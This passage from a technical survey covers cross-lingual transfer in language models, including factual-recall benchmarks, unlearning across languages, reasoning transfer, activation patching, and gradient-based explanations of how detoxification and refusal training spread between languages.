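2. Google's Gemini model wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article.
3. Human annotators threw out general-knowledge questions and added missing context. For instance, they changed a Hebrew question about the television series *Survivor* to specify the Israeli version.
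4. The team translated the remaining 384 questions into the other 11 languages, and annotators corrected the translations.

Models answer without a search tool. The overall score is the share of cases in which a model answers correctly in both the source and target languages. The transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the source language that the model also answers correctly in the target language, the same ratio that Lim and colleagues used for exam questions. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in German and 39 of those in Korean too, its overall score is 39% and its transfer score is 39/60, or 65%.

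In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Pro had the best overall score, 41.6%, and a transfer score of 65.0%. Open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had transfer scores between 17% and 40%. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, transfer ranged from 23.5% (Portuguese to Japanese) to 100% (German to Indonesian), and it was much higher between languages with the same script. Transfer also depended on direction, averaging 78.6% from Hindi but 59.6% into Hindi.

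Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly helpful hints. Its transfer score was 62.3% without a hint, 70.0% when the prompt named the source language, 75.8% when it gave the article's title in that language, and 96.0% when it included the article's text. The model could therefore understand the questions and express the answers. In many cases it had also stored the fact but did not retrieve it without a hint, since the title alone was enough for it to answer correctly.

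The scores may overstate transfer, because a fact without a Wikipedia article may still be in the training data. Some of these facts must appear elsewhere on the web in other languages.

### Recent scores and a fairer measure

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models and model settings on ECLeKTic in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* They argue that the transfer score rewards models simply for knowing more. Suppose a model gets every question right half the time, at random, in every language. It performs equally well in all of them, but its transfer score is only 50%, because it will get only half of the questions it answered correctly in German right in Korean.

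Their alternative is the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score. Each model answers every question ten times in each language. If s is the share of correct answers to a question in the source language and t is the average share in the target languages, then

HAT = Σ s t / Σ s²

where the sums run over all questions. This is the slope of the best straight line through the origin on a plot of t against s. The model that is right half the time everywhere has a HAT score of 0.25/0.25, or 100%.

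| Model | Accuracy in target languages | Transfer score | HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5% | 78.0% | 84.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.5% | 66.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 29.4% | 44.9% | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2% | 67.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1% | 70.0% | 74.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.4% | 61.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 18.0% | 53.5% | 80.1% |
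| Gemma 4 31B | 22.6% | 55.3% | 68.6% |

The choice of measure matters when comparing the two GPT-OSS models. The larger one has a clearly higher transfer score, but nearly all of the improvement comes from its knowing more facts in the source language.

Thinking, or writing out intermediate reasoning before answering, made a large difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash. About 95% of this reasoning was in English, whatever the language of the question, and it was 15% longer for questions in a target language. Bajpai and colleagues did not see the model translate whole questions into English. Some of the extra text may help the model connect a name in one language with its equivalent in another.

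The paper describes progress on ECLeKTic as stalled, which seems too pessimistic. In its strict split of models by whether their training data ended before January 2025, the older group had a median HAT score of 65% on held-out data, and the newer group had 75%.

Script still matters for facts. Averaged over all models, the HAT score was 79% between languages with the same script and 62% between languages with different ones. The amount of text in the target language may matter less. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025), GPT-5's scores on ECLeKTic were 45.3% for transfer from high-resource to low-resource languages and 45.8% for transfer between high-resource ones. However, none of ECLeKTic's 12 languages is very low-resource.

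### How much a foreign sentence teaches

Researchers who train a model themselves can control exactly which facts it sees in which language. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They added these facts to ordinary web text in two languages and trained models from scratch. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in varied wording, and the team used every combination of these numbers. They then fitted the equation

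accuracy in A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B)

and divided β_B by β_A to find how much an exposure in language B is worth compared with one in language A.

In a 360-million-parameter model trained on English and Arabic, reading a fact in one language added 0.9% as much to the model's knowledge of it in the other language as reading it in that other language. The model would have to read a fact about 110 times in Arabic to gain as much in English as from reading it once in English. The figure was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for English and Arabic in a 7-billion-parameter model. Yet the smaller English–Arabic model predicted English text slightly better than a model trained only on the English half of the data, so the Arabic text improved its English without giving it much access to facts it had read in Arabic.

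To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English with separate tokens, as Schäfer and colleagues had done. The value of a foreign exposure was indistinguishable from zero, even in models with 7 billion parameters. They then forced equivalent tokens to share part of their embeddings. Sharing 20% of each embedding raised the value to 8.6%, and sharing 50% raised it to 82.7%.

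Real languages have no such one-to-one match between tokens, so the team replaced each Arabic word with an English equivalent and kept the Arabic grammar and word order. One sentence became "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". The method raised the value of a foreign exposure from 0.9% to 12.6% for Arabic and from 1.9% to 23.3% for Russian. When the team shuffled the dictionary so that paired words no longer matched in meaning, the value was only 3.0%. Writing Arabic in Latin letters did not help.

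A shared alphabet is therefore not enough. The advantage of a shared script in ECLeKTic may come from names and related words that look alike, and romanised Arabic and English share few of these. Separate tokens also explain only part of the gap, because most of it remained after the team replaced the Arabic words. Blum and colleagues' account, that a model separates languages when knowing the language helps it predict the answer, could explain some of the rest.

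These percentages measure the value of one exposure, but a production model's training data may repeat a fact many times, so low percentages could be compatible with transfer scores of 60% or more on ECLeKTic. At 5.9%, a thousand foreign-language exposures are worth about 59 native ones, which could be enough to learn the fact. Production models are also larger, and their training data may mention the same people and places in many languages.

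*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested transfer with real facts. The researchers trained an existing model further on Persian text after removing every mention of the people and things in the test questions. When the wrong options were plausible, the model answered 39.9% of questions correctly in Persian if it knew the fact in English, and 24.4% if it did not. Guessing would give about 26%. The model could therefore use some of its English knowledge in Persian, but not most of it.

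### Removing facts in one language

Developers sometimes need a model to forget something, such as personal data or copyrighted text. If the model stores a fact separately for each language, deleting it in English could leave it available in Spanish. Lizzo and Heck tested this with facts about fictional authors from the TOFU benchmark. They translated the facts from English into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters. They then applied several unlearning methods in one language and tested the models in the others.

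Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test. In TOFU's original design, the test compares the model with one that never learned the facts, so a high value means the two are hard to tell apart. Values above 0.1 count as successful forgetting. This criterion is lenient because failing to detect a difference does not prove that none exists. Model utility measures how well the model still performs on other material. The table shows results for Llama 3 after unlearning in English.

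| Method | Utility in English | Forget quality in English | Utility in Spanish | Forget quality in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | below 0.001 | 0.59 | below 0.001 |
| Gradient difference | 0.59 | below 0.001 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| NPO | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.09 | below 0.001 |
| FLAT | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.42 | below 0.001 |
| UNLEARN | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.20 |

Gradient difference increases the model's error on the unwanted facts while preserving its accuracy on others. NPO and FLAT also use further training to make the unwanted answers less likely. None of the three made the model forget the facts in Spanish, but all of them damaged its Spanish. Gradient difference almost destroyed the model's Spanish while leaving its English nearly intact.

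UNLEARN, Lizzo and Heck's own method of removing directions in weight space, was the only method to cross the threshold in a language other than the one used for unlearning. In Llama 3, unlearning in English did not carry over to Hindi in its own script (forget quality 0.04), but it did carry over to Hindi in Latin letters (0.17). Chinese followed the same pattern in Aya-23. Unlearning in Spanish left the facts almost untouched in Hindi in its own script.

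Forgetting was more reliable in every held-out language when Lizzo and Heck unlearned the facts in all the other languages. A developer who has to delete a fact would need to check more than the language of the deletion request.

### Following instructions with few examples

A pretrained model continues text, and instruction tuning teaches it to carry out requests instead. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned the multilingual models BLOOM and mT5 on many tasks with English instructions. The models also became better at tasks in other languages, without any task examples in those languages. Adding training tasks in more languages improved the results further.

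In 2024 Shaham and colleagues found that adding only about 40 examples in other languages to an English instruction-tuning set improved a model's ability to follow instructions in many languages, including some not among the examples. Forty examples are hardly enough to teach a language, so more plausibly the model already had the necessary abilities from pretraining and learned from the examples to use them outside English.

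### Reasoning trained in English

Reasoning models learn to write long chains of intermediate steps, and much of the training material for this is in English. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, Yong and colleagues (2025) studied s1, a family of models whose developers had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models on only 1,000 English examples from science and mathematics. The researchers tested s1 on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages.

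The table compares three 14-billion-parameter models. The second column shows the original Qwen model when given eight worked examples in the language of the problem. R1-Distill-Qwen is a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 English and Chinese examples.

| Language | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 with worked examples | s1 | R1-Distill-Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.0% | 88.0% | 92.8% | 83.6% |
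| Chinese | 84.0% | 83.6% | 86.4% | 79.6% |
| French | 67.6% | 68.4% | 85.2% | 74.4% |
| Japanese | 70.4% | 76.0% | 83.6% | 78.4% |
| Telugu | 50.8% | 53.2% | 59.6% | 22.4% |
| Swahili | 40.4% | 46.8% | 55.6% | 22.4% |
| Average of 11 languages | 70.9% | 74.1% | 80.9% | 67.4% |

Training in English improved s1 in every language, including Swahili, where the original model was weakest. But s1 still solved far fewer problems in Swahili and Telugu than in English. R1-Distill-Qwen did much worse than s1 in those two languages, and Yong and colleagues suggest that its longer training in English and Chinese weakened its ability in other languages. The two reasoning models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show that the longer training caused the gap.

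The researchers also raised the limit on the models' reasoning from 500 to 8,000 tokens. Average accuracy in languages other than English rose by 9.4 points in the 14-billion-parameter model but only 1.8 points in the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Models with 3 billion parameters or more benefited consistently.

The models reasoned mostly in English. When s1 received a Japanese problem about how much fibre a robe needs, it quoted the Japanese phrase for "half of that" and worked out in English what "that" referred to. Yong and colleagues call this pattern "quote-and-think". It suggests that multilingual pretraining lets the model understand the problem, while English fine-tuning teaches it to work through problems. When the researchers made the models reason in other languages, the models did better in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones.

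Longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy outside science and mathematics, and sometimes lowered it on questions about local customs. This was true even in English, so the limit seems to come more from the subject of the training examples than from their language.

Later models have closed most of the gap in mathematics. Bajpai and colleagues used a version of MGSM with corrected translations and found that Gemini 3 Flash solved 99.3% of the non-English problems. The median HAT score rose from 90% in older models to 97% in newer ones on this test, and from 75% to 93% on a broader exam in 29 languages. Script made almost no difference on either test. A mathematics problem contains most of the information the model needs, whereas a factual question requires the model to recognise a name and recall a fact it may have read with that name spelled differently. Some of the improvement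 could come from test questions in the training data.

### Repairing answers with English hidden states

None of these results shows whether shared hidden states cause the transfer. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Can you map it to English?*, using activation patching in Llama-3.1-8B. In one experiment, they used 148 multiple-choice questions about short passages, all of which the model answered correctly in English but wrongly in Italian. For each question, they patched the English hidden state at the second-to-last token into the Italian run, one layer at a time.

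At layer 14 of 32, the patch corrected 102 of the 148 answers. The English state might have carried only the letter of the right option, so the researchers repeated the test with states from unrelated English questions that had the same correct letter. For 61 questions, only the state from the matching question worked. Patches in the early layers rarely helped. In the late layers, the second-to-last token no longer had much influence, probably because its information had already reached the last one.

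This is strong evidence that the Italian computation can use a state from the English one, but weaker evidence that a poor match between the languages caused the original errors. The English state came from a run in which the model had understood the passage, so it may have contained the answer as well as the meaning of the question. The control rules out the letter as the explanation, but not the content of the answer. A state from a successful French run might have worked just as well.

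Ravisankar and colleagues also checked whether the model's representation of a question was closer to that of the English version when the model answered correctly. This was true in 30 of 33 comparisons across languages, tests and measures of similarity, but only 8 of the differences were statistically significant. The patching results are more informative, though they cover only one model, languages it officially supports, and multiple-choice questions.

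### When the model takes a wrong turn between facts

Some questions require a chain of facts. To name the capital of the country of which the actor Anna Faris is a citizen, a model has to get from Faris to the United States and from there to Washington. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did this correctly in English but answered "Toronto" in Italian. To trace the error, they estimated how much each neuron and attention head contributed to the difference between the two answers:

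effect ≈ (activation in English − activation in Italian) × (change in score per unit of activation)

The score measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one. If a neuron's activation is 3 in English and 1 in Italian, and each unit of activation adds 0.05 to the score, its estimated effect is 0.1. The method approximates activation patching without a separate run for every component.

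Across 100 questions, the researchers found many influential neurons shared by several languages, including ones for the United States and Washington. Of the ten most important attention heads, seven were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. In the Faris example, a head that led to the "America" neurons in English led to the "Canada" neurons in Italian. When the researchers strengthened the "America" neurons and suppressed the "Canada" ones, the model answered "Washington" in Italian.

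Sun and colleagues conclude that the model has the knowledge in both languages but cannot always retrieve it. The intervention supports only part of this claim. It shows that the model can get from America to Washington in Italian, but the researchers supplied the step from Anna Faris to America themselves, so it doesn't show that the model can make that step. The shared neurons also represent a country and a city that must have appeared in the model's training data in every major language. The connection between a less famous person and a country could still be specific to the language in which the model learned it, as Gaber and colleagues' results would suggest.

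To repair the errors, the team fine-tuned only the 40 most important attention heads on 2,000 Japanese questions that the model had answered correctly in English but not in Japanese. The table compares this with other kinds of training on the same data. DPO trains a model to prefer right answers to wrong ones, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| What the team trained | Japanese | English | Average of 8 languages | MMLU in English |
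|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 23.0% | 15.3% | 74.7% |
| Whole model | 22.4% | 12.3% | 15.2% | 6.1% |
| Whole model, with DPO | 24.1% | 15.5% | 16.0% | 10.5% |
| 100 lowest-ranked heads | 17.1% | 26.7% | 17.6% | not reported |
| 40 highest-ranked heads | 20.3% | 27.4% | 18.6% | 74.1% |

Training the whole model gave the best Japanese scores but ruined much of what it could do elsewhere. Training 40 heads avoided this and improved all eight languages. But training the 100 heads that the method ranked lowest produced an average gain about two-thirds as large, so the benefit seems to come more from changing only a small part of the model than from finding the right part. Accuracy remained low even in English, so most of the model's failures on these questions don't come from poor transfer between languages.

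### Training the middle layers to match

If similar middle-layer states across languages help a skill transfer, developers could train a model to make those states more similar. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, first found that ordinary fine-tuning does not have this effect. In Llama 3, translation retrieval accuracy averaged below 50% across 35 languages, and fine-tuning on a task barely changed it, even with training data in several languages.

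They therefore alternated between training on the task and training on pairs of translated sentences. For each sentence s and its translation t, the alignment step reduces the loss

L = −ln [ exp(sim(s, t)) / Σᵥ exp(sim(s, v)) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity between two sentences' average hidden states in the middle layer, and v runs over the candidate translations in the batch. In practice, a further constant controls how strongly the loss penalises near misses. Suppose a sentence has a similarity of 0.8 with its translation and 0.3 and 0.1 with two other sentences. The loss is 0.74. If training changes the similarities to 0.9, 0 and 0, it falls to 0.60. The other sentences are necessary because a model could otherwise reduce the loss by making all its hidden states alike.

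One of the tasks was slot filling, in which a model picks out details such as the time and place from a spoken command. Liu and Niehues fine-tuned models on commands in English, Arabic, Spanish, Russian and Chinese and tested them in 15 other languages. For five of the 15, including Welsh and Swahili, they also supplied sentences paired with their English translations, in some cases only a few hundred pairs.

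| Model and training | F1, 15 new languages | F1, the 5 with translation pairs | Translation retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, task only | 60.2 | 51.7 | 39.4% |
| Llama 3, task and alignment | 61.7 | 55.5 | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5, task only | 53.5 | 41.6 | 20.9% |
| Qwen2.5, task and alignment | 55.3 | 46.5 | 20.5% |

The gains were modest and came mostly from the languages with translation pairs. The other ten languages improved by an average of only 0.4 points. In Llama 3, retrieval almost doubled while the F1 score rose by 1.5 points, so a large increase in similarity produced a small increase in transfer. In Qwen2.5, the task score rose although average retrieval did not. The extra training may have helped Qwen2.5 without improving alignment, or averaging over layers may have hidden a change in the middle layers.

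Results for translation were mixed as well. Llama 3 improved by 1.5 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when translating from English into three languages not used in fine-tuning. Qwen2.5 gained almost nothing in that direction and became slightly worse at the language pairs it had trained on. Liu and Niehues suggest that translation pairs centred on English may suit Qwen less well because its pretraining was less focused on English.

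Alignment training has so far done little to help facts transfer between languages. Gaber and colleagues tried similar losses while pretraining their English–Arabic model, but training on a fact in one language still helped only 2.5% as much in the other language as in the original.

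## Why training a behaviour in one language changes it in others

Fine-tuning a model on English examples changes weights that the model also uses for French. How much its French behaviour changes depends on how similarly the model uses those weights for the two languages. A short calculation makes this relationship precise for a single training step.

### The effect of one training step

Let L_A be the loss, or prediction error, on an example in language A and L_B the loss on an example in language B. In the simplest training method, a step on the example in A changes the weights by −η∇L_A, where ∇L_A is the gradient of the loss and the learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. If the step is small enough,

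change in L_B ≈ −η (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

If the dot product is positive, training on A therefore also reduces the error in B. If it is negative, training on A increases the error in B.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used this approximation to find which training examples had influenced a prediction. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the estimates correlated at 0.978 with the actual changes in loss at each step. *Gradient Vaccine* (2020) reported that related languages had more similar gradients in translation models, and that this similarity correlated with better translation. Blum and colleagues' gradient-based unification score, which closely tracked the transfer of facts, relies on the same idea.

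Many of a model's weights are in linear layers, which multiply a hidden state by a matrix of weights. For such a layer, the dot product of the gradients splits into two smaller ones, a shortcut that *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) uses to save computation:

∇L_A · ∇L_B = (δ_A · δ_B) × (h_A · h_B)

Here h is the hidden state that enters the layer, and δ is the output-side gradient, which lists how the loss would change with each of the layer's outputs. The training step shifts the layer's output by −ηδ_A(h_A · h_A) for the example in A and by −ηδ_A(h_A · h_B) for the example in B. Therefore

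shift in B / shift in A = (h_A · h_B) / (h_A · h_A)

If the output-side gradients are the same, the loss in B also falls by this fraction of the fall in A. When the two hidden states have equal length, the fraction is their cosine similarity. This is a reason to expect more transfer between languages with similar hidden states, if both languages need the same change in the layer's output.

### A toy example

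In this invented example, each hidden state has three numbers, the first for content that the languages share, the second for language A and the third for language B. A linear layer turns the state into a score, and the model shows a behaviour, such as refusing a request, when the score is above 0. The score starts at −1 in both languages, and training on A raises A's score by 2.

| Case | State in A | State in B | Ratio | Final score in A | Final score in B |
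|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shared part | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 1) | 4/5 = 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Small shared part | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 2) | 1/5 = 0.2 | 1 | −0.6 |

With a large shared part, the score in B rises by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the behaviour appears in both languages. With a small shared part, the score in B rises by only 0.4, and the behaviour appears only in A. Training would then have to raise the score in A by more than 5 before the behaviour appeared in B. Training may stop well before that, because the gradient shrinks once the model does well on its training examples.

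A behaviour can also stay in A when the hidden states are similar. Suppose that, in the case with the large shared part, training increases the weight for A's language part by 2 and changes no other weight. The score for (2, 1, 0) rises by 2, while the score for (2, 0, 1) stays at −1. Training could produce something close to this if the data included examples in B without the behaviour, since these would counteract any change to the weight for the shared part.

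Contrasting examples within one language have the opposite effect. In the case with the small shared part, let (1, 2, 0) be a harmful request in A and (−1, 2, 0) a harmless one. If training pushes the score up for the harmful request and down equally hard for the harmless one, the weights change in proportion to

(1, 2, 0) − (−1, 2, 0) = (2, 0, 0)

The language part cancels out, so a harmful request in B, (1, 0, 2), gets the same increase as one in A, even though the cosine between their states is only 0.2. Transfer between two languages can therefore be complete even when their representations differ a lot overall, if the model represents the contrast taught in training the same way in both.

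### What the toy example leaves out

A real model has many layers, each with its own ratio, and nonlinear steps between them. The output-side gradients may also differ between languages. Near the end of the model, training on English refusals makes the word *Sorry* more probable, which does little to make a French refusal more likely. In the middle layers, the gradients for the two languages are more likely to point in similar directions, because later layers can turn the same shared state into *Sorry* or *Désolé*. Gradients seem to vary with depth. *GradSim* (2023) found that the similarity between different languages' gradients mainly reflected how closely related the languages were in the lower layers, but was more linked to task performance in the upper layers.

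The calculation also assumes that the training method follows the gradient directly, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight according to its past gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much individual training examples contributed to a model's performance. Estimates that assumed plain gradient descent had a correlation of only about 0.11 with the true contributions under Adam. When the estimates took Adam's rescaling into account, the correlation rose above 0.99. The principle therefore still holds, but the gradient for B has to be compared with the step that Adam takes.

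Gradients change over the many steps of fine-tuning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the similarity between two examples' gradients stayed fairly stable during training, but the evidence again comes from experiments on handwritten digits.

*Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that making the representations of different languages more similar in encoder models (relatives of BERT) did not improve transfer. The dependence on two factors may help explain this result. Alignment training can increase h_A · h_B without making the output-side gradients agree, or increase similarity in parts of the state that the task does not use.

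### English training against toxic text

The account predicts that training in one language should change behaviour in others, that the change should occur through components the languages share, and that it should be larger for languages with more similar hidden states. Li, Yong and Bach (2024) provide evidence on all three predictions in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*.

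The researchers trained six models to avoid toxic text, meaning text that is abusive, hateful or obscene. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, to make the models prefer the non-toxic ones. They then had the models write 25 short continuations for each of about 1,000 prompts likely to elicit toxic text, in each of 17 languages. An automatic scorer called Perspective rated the continuations for toxicity.

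The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. It also gives their perplexity under a separate language model, as a measure of fluency (lower is better).

| Model | Toxic before | Toxic after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
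| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

After training, mGPT continued a hateful Spanish prompt in the style of a news report, where it had previously written an insult. The effect was smaller in the larger models, but the researchers had trained those with adapters, small sets of added weights that came to less than 2% of the total. The smaller BLOOM model also remained more toxic when trained with adapters than with full training, so model size is probably not the main reason for the weaker effect.

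The rise in perplexity suggests some loss of fluency, though part of the rise may be unavoidable because many of the prompts already contained toxic words, and a polite continuation of a hateful sentence is less predictable than a hateful one. The 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM model did about as well as before on three tests of knowledge and reasoning in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese. It had been only slightly better than guessing on one of them, MMLU, to begin with, so that test could not have revealed much damage.

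#### The neurons responsible

To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues examined the feed-forward parts of mGPT. The output of such a part is a sum over its neurons:

output = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ, where aⱼ = σ(kⱼ · x)

Here x is the hidden state. The key vector kⱼ determines how strongly neuron j responds to it, and the value vector vⱼ is what the neuron adds to the state. The function σ lets positive numbers through and mostly blocks negative ones. The researchers searched for neurons that promote toxic text as follows:

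1. They trained a probe on English internet comments to recognise toxicity from the hidden states of the last layer.
2. Out of mGPT's 196,608 neurons, they selected the 100 whose value vectors were most similar to the probe's direction.
3. They kept the 36 that were active on average while mGPT continued the English test prompts.

Although the search used only English, many of these neurons promoted related words in several languages. One in layer 13 raised the scores of the English *propaganda*, the German *Politiker* ("politician") and the beginning of the Russian word for propaganda. Lowering the activations of all 36 neurons reduced the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising the activations of four neurons linked to sexual content made the model continue harmless openings such as "I want to" with obscene text in English, Chinese, French and Spanish.

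Before DPO, the 36 neurons responded to toxic prompts in many languages. After DPO, their activations were lower in all of those languages. The toy example predicts this, because if English training changes a neuron's key vector in proportion to English hidden states, the neuron's input on French text changes in proportion to the dot product of the French and English hidden states.

The interventions show that the 36 neurons can control toxicity in many languages, but not that DPO works mainly through them, because DPO changed the rest of the network too. The neurons' activations could also have fallen because earlier layers sent them different states, even if their key vectors changed little. At least 11 of the 36 neurons had no recognisable toxic theme. A comparison with 36 random neurons would make the result more convincing.

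#### Predicting transfer

Li and colleagues then tested whether similar hidden states predict transfer. For 200 toxic prompts per language, they measured how accurately mGPT's hidden states could be used to match each prompt to its English translation, averaged over all layers. They compared this accuracy with the percentage fall in the toxicity of the worst of the 25 continuations. The correlation across languages was 0.73 in mGPT and ranged from 0.59 to 0.78 in three other models.

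Toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish and Swedish, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, even though Czech uses the Latin alphabet. The last four also had the least text in mGPT's training data, which could explain both their weaker alignment with English and the weaker transfer. A correlation of 0.73 leaves almost half of the variation between languages unexplained. Because Perspective covers only languages with a fair amount of text, the study could not test the low-resource languages where the account predicts the weakest transfer.

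### Detoxification in other languages

Later work started from languages other than English. In *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 300 non-toxic sentences in a single language, without toxic sentences for contrast. They asked the models to complete toxic sentences in seven languages. The table shows how many points the toxicity score of aya-expanse-8B fell. The score initially averaged 23 points. Negative numbers mean the model became more toxic.

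| Training language | Reduction in the same language | Average reduction in seven languages |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 16.2 | 10.4 |
| German | 12.8 | 9.3 |
| Arabic | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| English | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| Hindi | −12.7 | −9.6 |

Beniwal and colleagues conclude that detoxification transfers better between languages with similar scripts and similar shares of the pretraining data. But training in English or Hindi failed to detoxify the model even in the language used for training, so the poor results in other languages are not failures of transfer. If anything, both good and bad effects spread readily. Hindi training, for example, raised the toxicity score by 16.9 points in German and 14.6 in Russian. The languages may share components for toxic text, or the Hindi training may have damaged the model more generally.

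The toy example suggests one reason DPO worked so much better in Li and colleagues' experiments. DPO compares two continuations in the same language, so the language part tends to cancel out, whereas training only on non-toxic sentences teaches the model everything those sentences have in common, including their language. This is only a hypothesis, because the studies also used different models and very different amounts of data.

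*Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) identified neurons that contribute to refusals both in English and in languages with less training text, so toxicity is not the only behaviour that involves neurons shared between languages.

### Task vectors that work across languages

A few examples in the prompt are often enough to make a model perform a task without fine-tuning. Researchers can extract the resulting internal signal as a function vector, a kind of task vector. If the same vector works in several languages, the model has a shared direction for the task, which training could strengthen or weaken.

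In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted function vectors for translation from three models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. They gave each model a list of English words with their French translations, then the same list with the translations shuffled. They patched one attention head at a time from the correct prompts into the shuffled ones to find the heads that did most to restore the right answer. The function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs. They repeated this for German and Spanish.

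They then added a vector to the hidden state while the model processed a new word, with no examples in the prompt. The correct translation moved up the model's ranking of next tokens in all ten languages tested, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. For the word *password*, the tokens that gained most in Llama-3.2-3B included the Spanish, Chinese and Czech words for it. Six to eight of the ten most important attention heads were the same whatever the target language. Removing the vector's direction from the hidden states made translation worse in several languages but changed scores on other tests by at most one or two points.

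A word that rises from 10,000th to 5,000th place is still very unlikely to appear, so a better rank does not mean the translation is correct. The source language was always English, so the experiment shows sharing between output languages but does not test it between input languages.

In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had models name the emotions in sentences written in English, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian. In a deliberately confusing version, the prompt also listed irrelevant labels such as colours. Qwen3-8B scored 0 out of 100 in Chinese on this version. With a function vector, it scored 42.2 when the vector came from Chinese examples, 41.4 when it came from English examples and 42.7 when it came from Russian examples.

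The vectors from different languages had cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3-8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. Vectors for unrelated tasks might also be similar, so the improvement in performance is better evidence of a shared representation. But part of that improvement may come from the vector simply signalling that the answer should be an emotion, since without it the model labelled one sentence expressing fear "yellow".

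Function vectors illustrate one form that a transferable change from fine-tuning could take. If fine-tuning has the effect of adding the same vector to every hidden state, whatever the input, the shift is equally large in every language, and the behaviour should transfer wherever later layers respond to that vector in the same way. Function vectors do not show whether fine-tuning works like this, because they change hidden states without changing the weights.

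Vectors that represent a language itself are less interchangeable. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) improved performance in 12 languages by adding a vector for the language of the task. The average score was 65.9 with the right language's vector, 63.6 with the nearest other language's and 62.1 with the most distant language's. Random vectors gave 62.4, so the most distant language's vector was no better than a random one.

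### When the language parts overlap

The toy example assumes that the language parts of A and B are at right angles. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, examined how far this is true for eight Germanic and Romance languages in three models. For each of the 28 pairs of languages, they took the output embeddings of words and their translations and averaged the differences, which gave a direction from one language to the other. To compare two directions u and v, they used an adjusted dot product:

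⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

Σ is the covariance of the output embeddings, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The adjustment gives less weight to directions in which embeddings vary a lot across the vocabulary. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If the embeddings have a variance of 9 in the first number and 1 in the second, with no correlation between them, the adjusted product is 9/9 − 1/1 = 0, so the apparent similarity came entirely from variation common to the whole vocabulary.

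After this adjustment, most directions that did not share a language were nearly at right angles to each other. The remaining overlap was generally greater when the languages were similar. For example, the direction from Italian to Portuguese also partly separated French text from Spanish text. Some of the overlap reflected spelling conventions, such as the capitalisation of German nouns.

In the toy example, overlap of this kind increases transfer, especially when the shared part is small. Suppose B is related to A and has the state (1, 1.2, 1.6) instead of (1, 0, 2). The ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.68, and the final score in B rises from −0.6 to 0.36, so the behaviour now appears. Even an update to A's language part alone would affect a related language.

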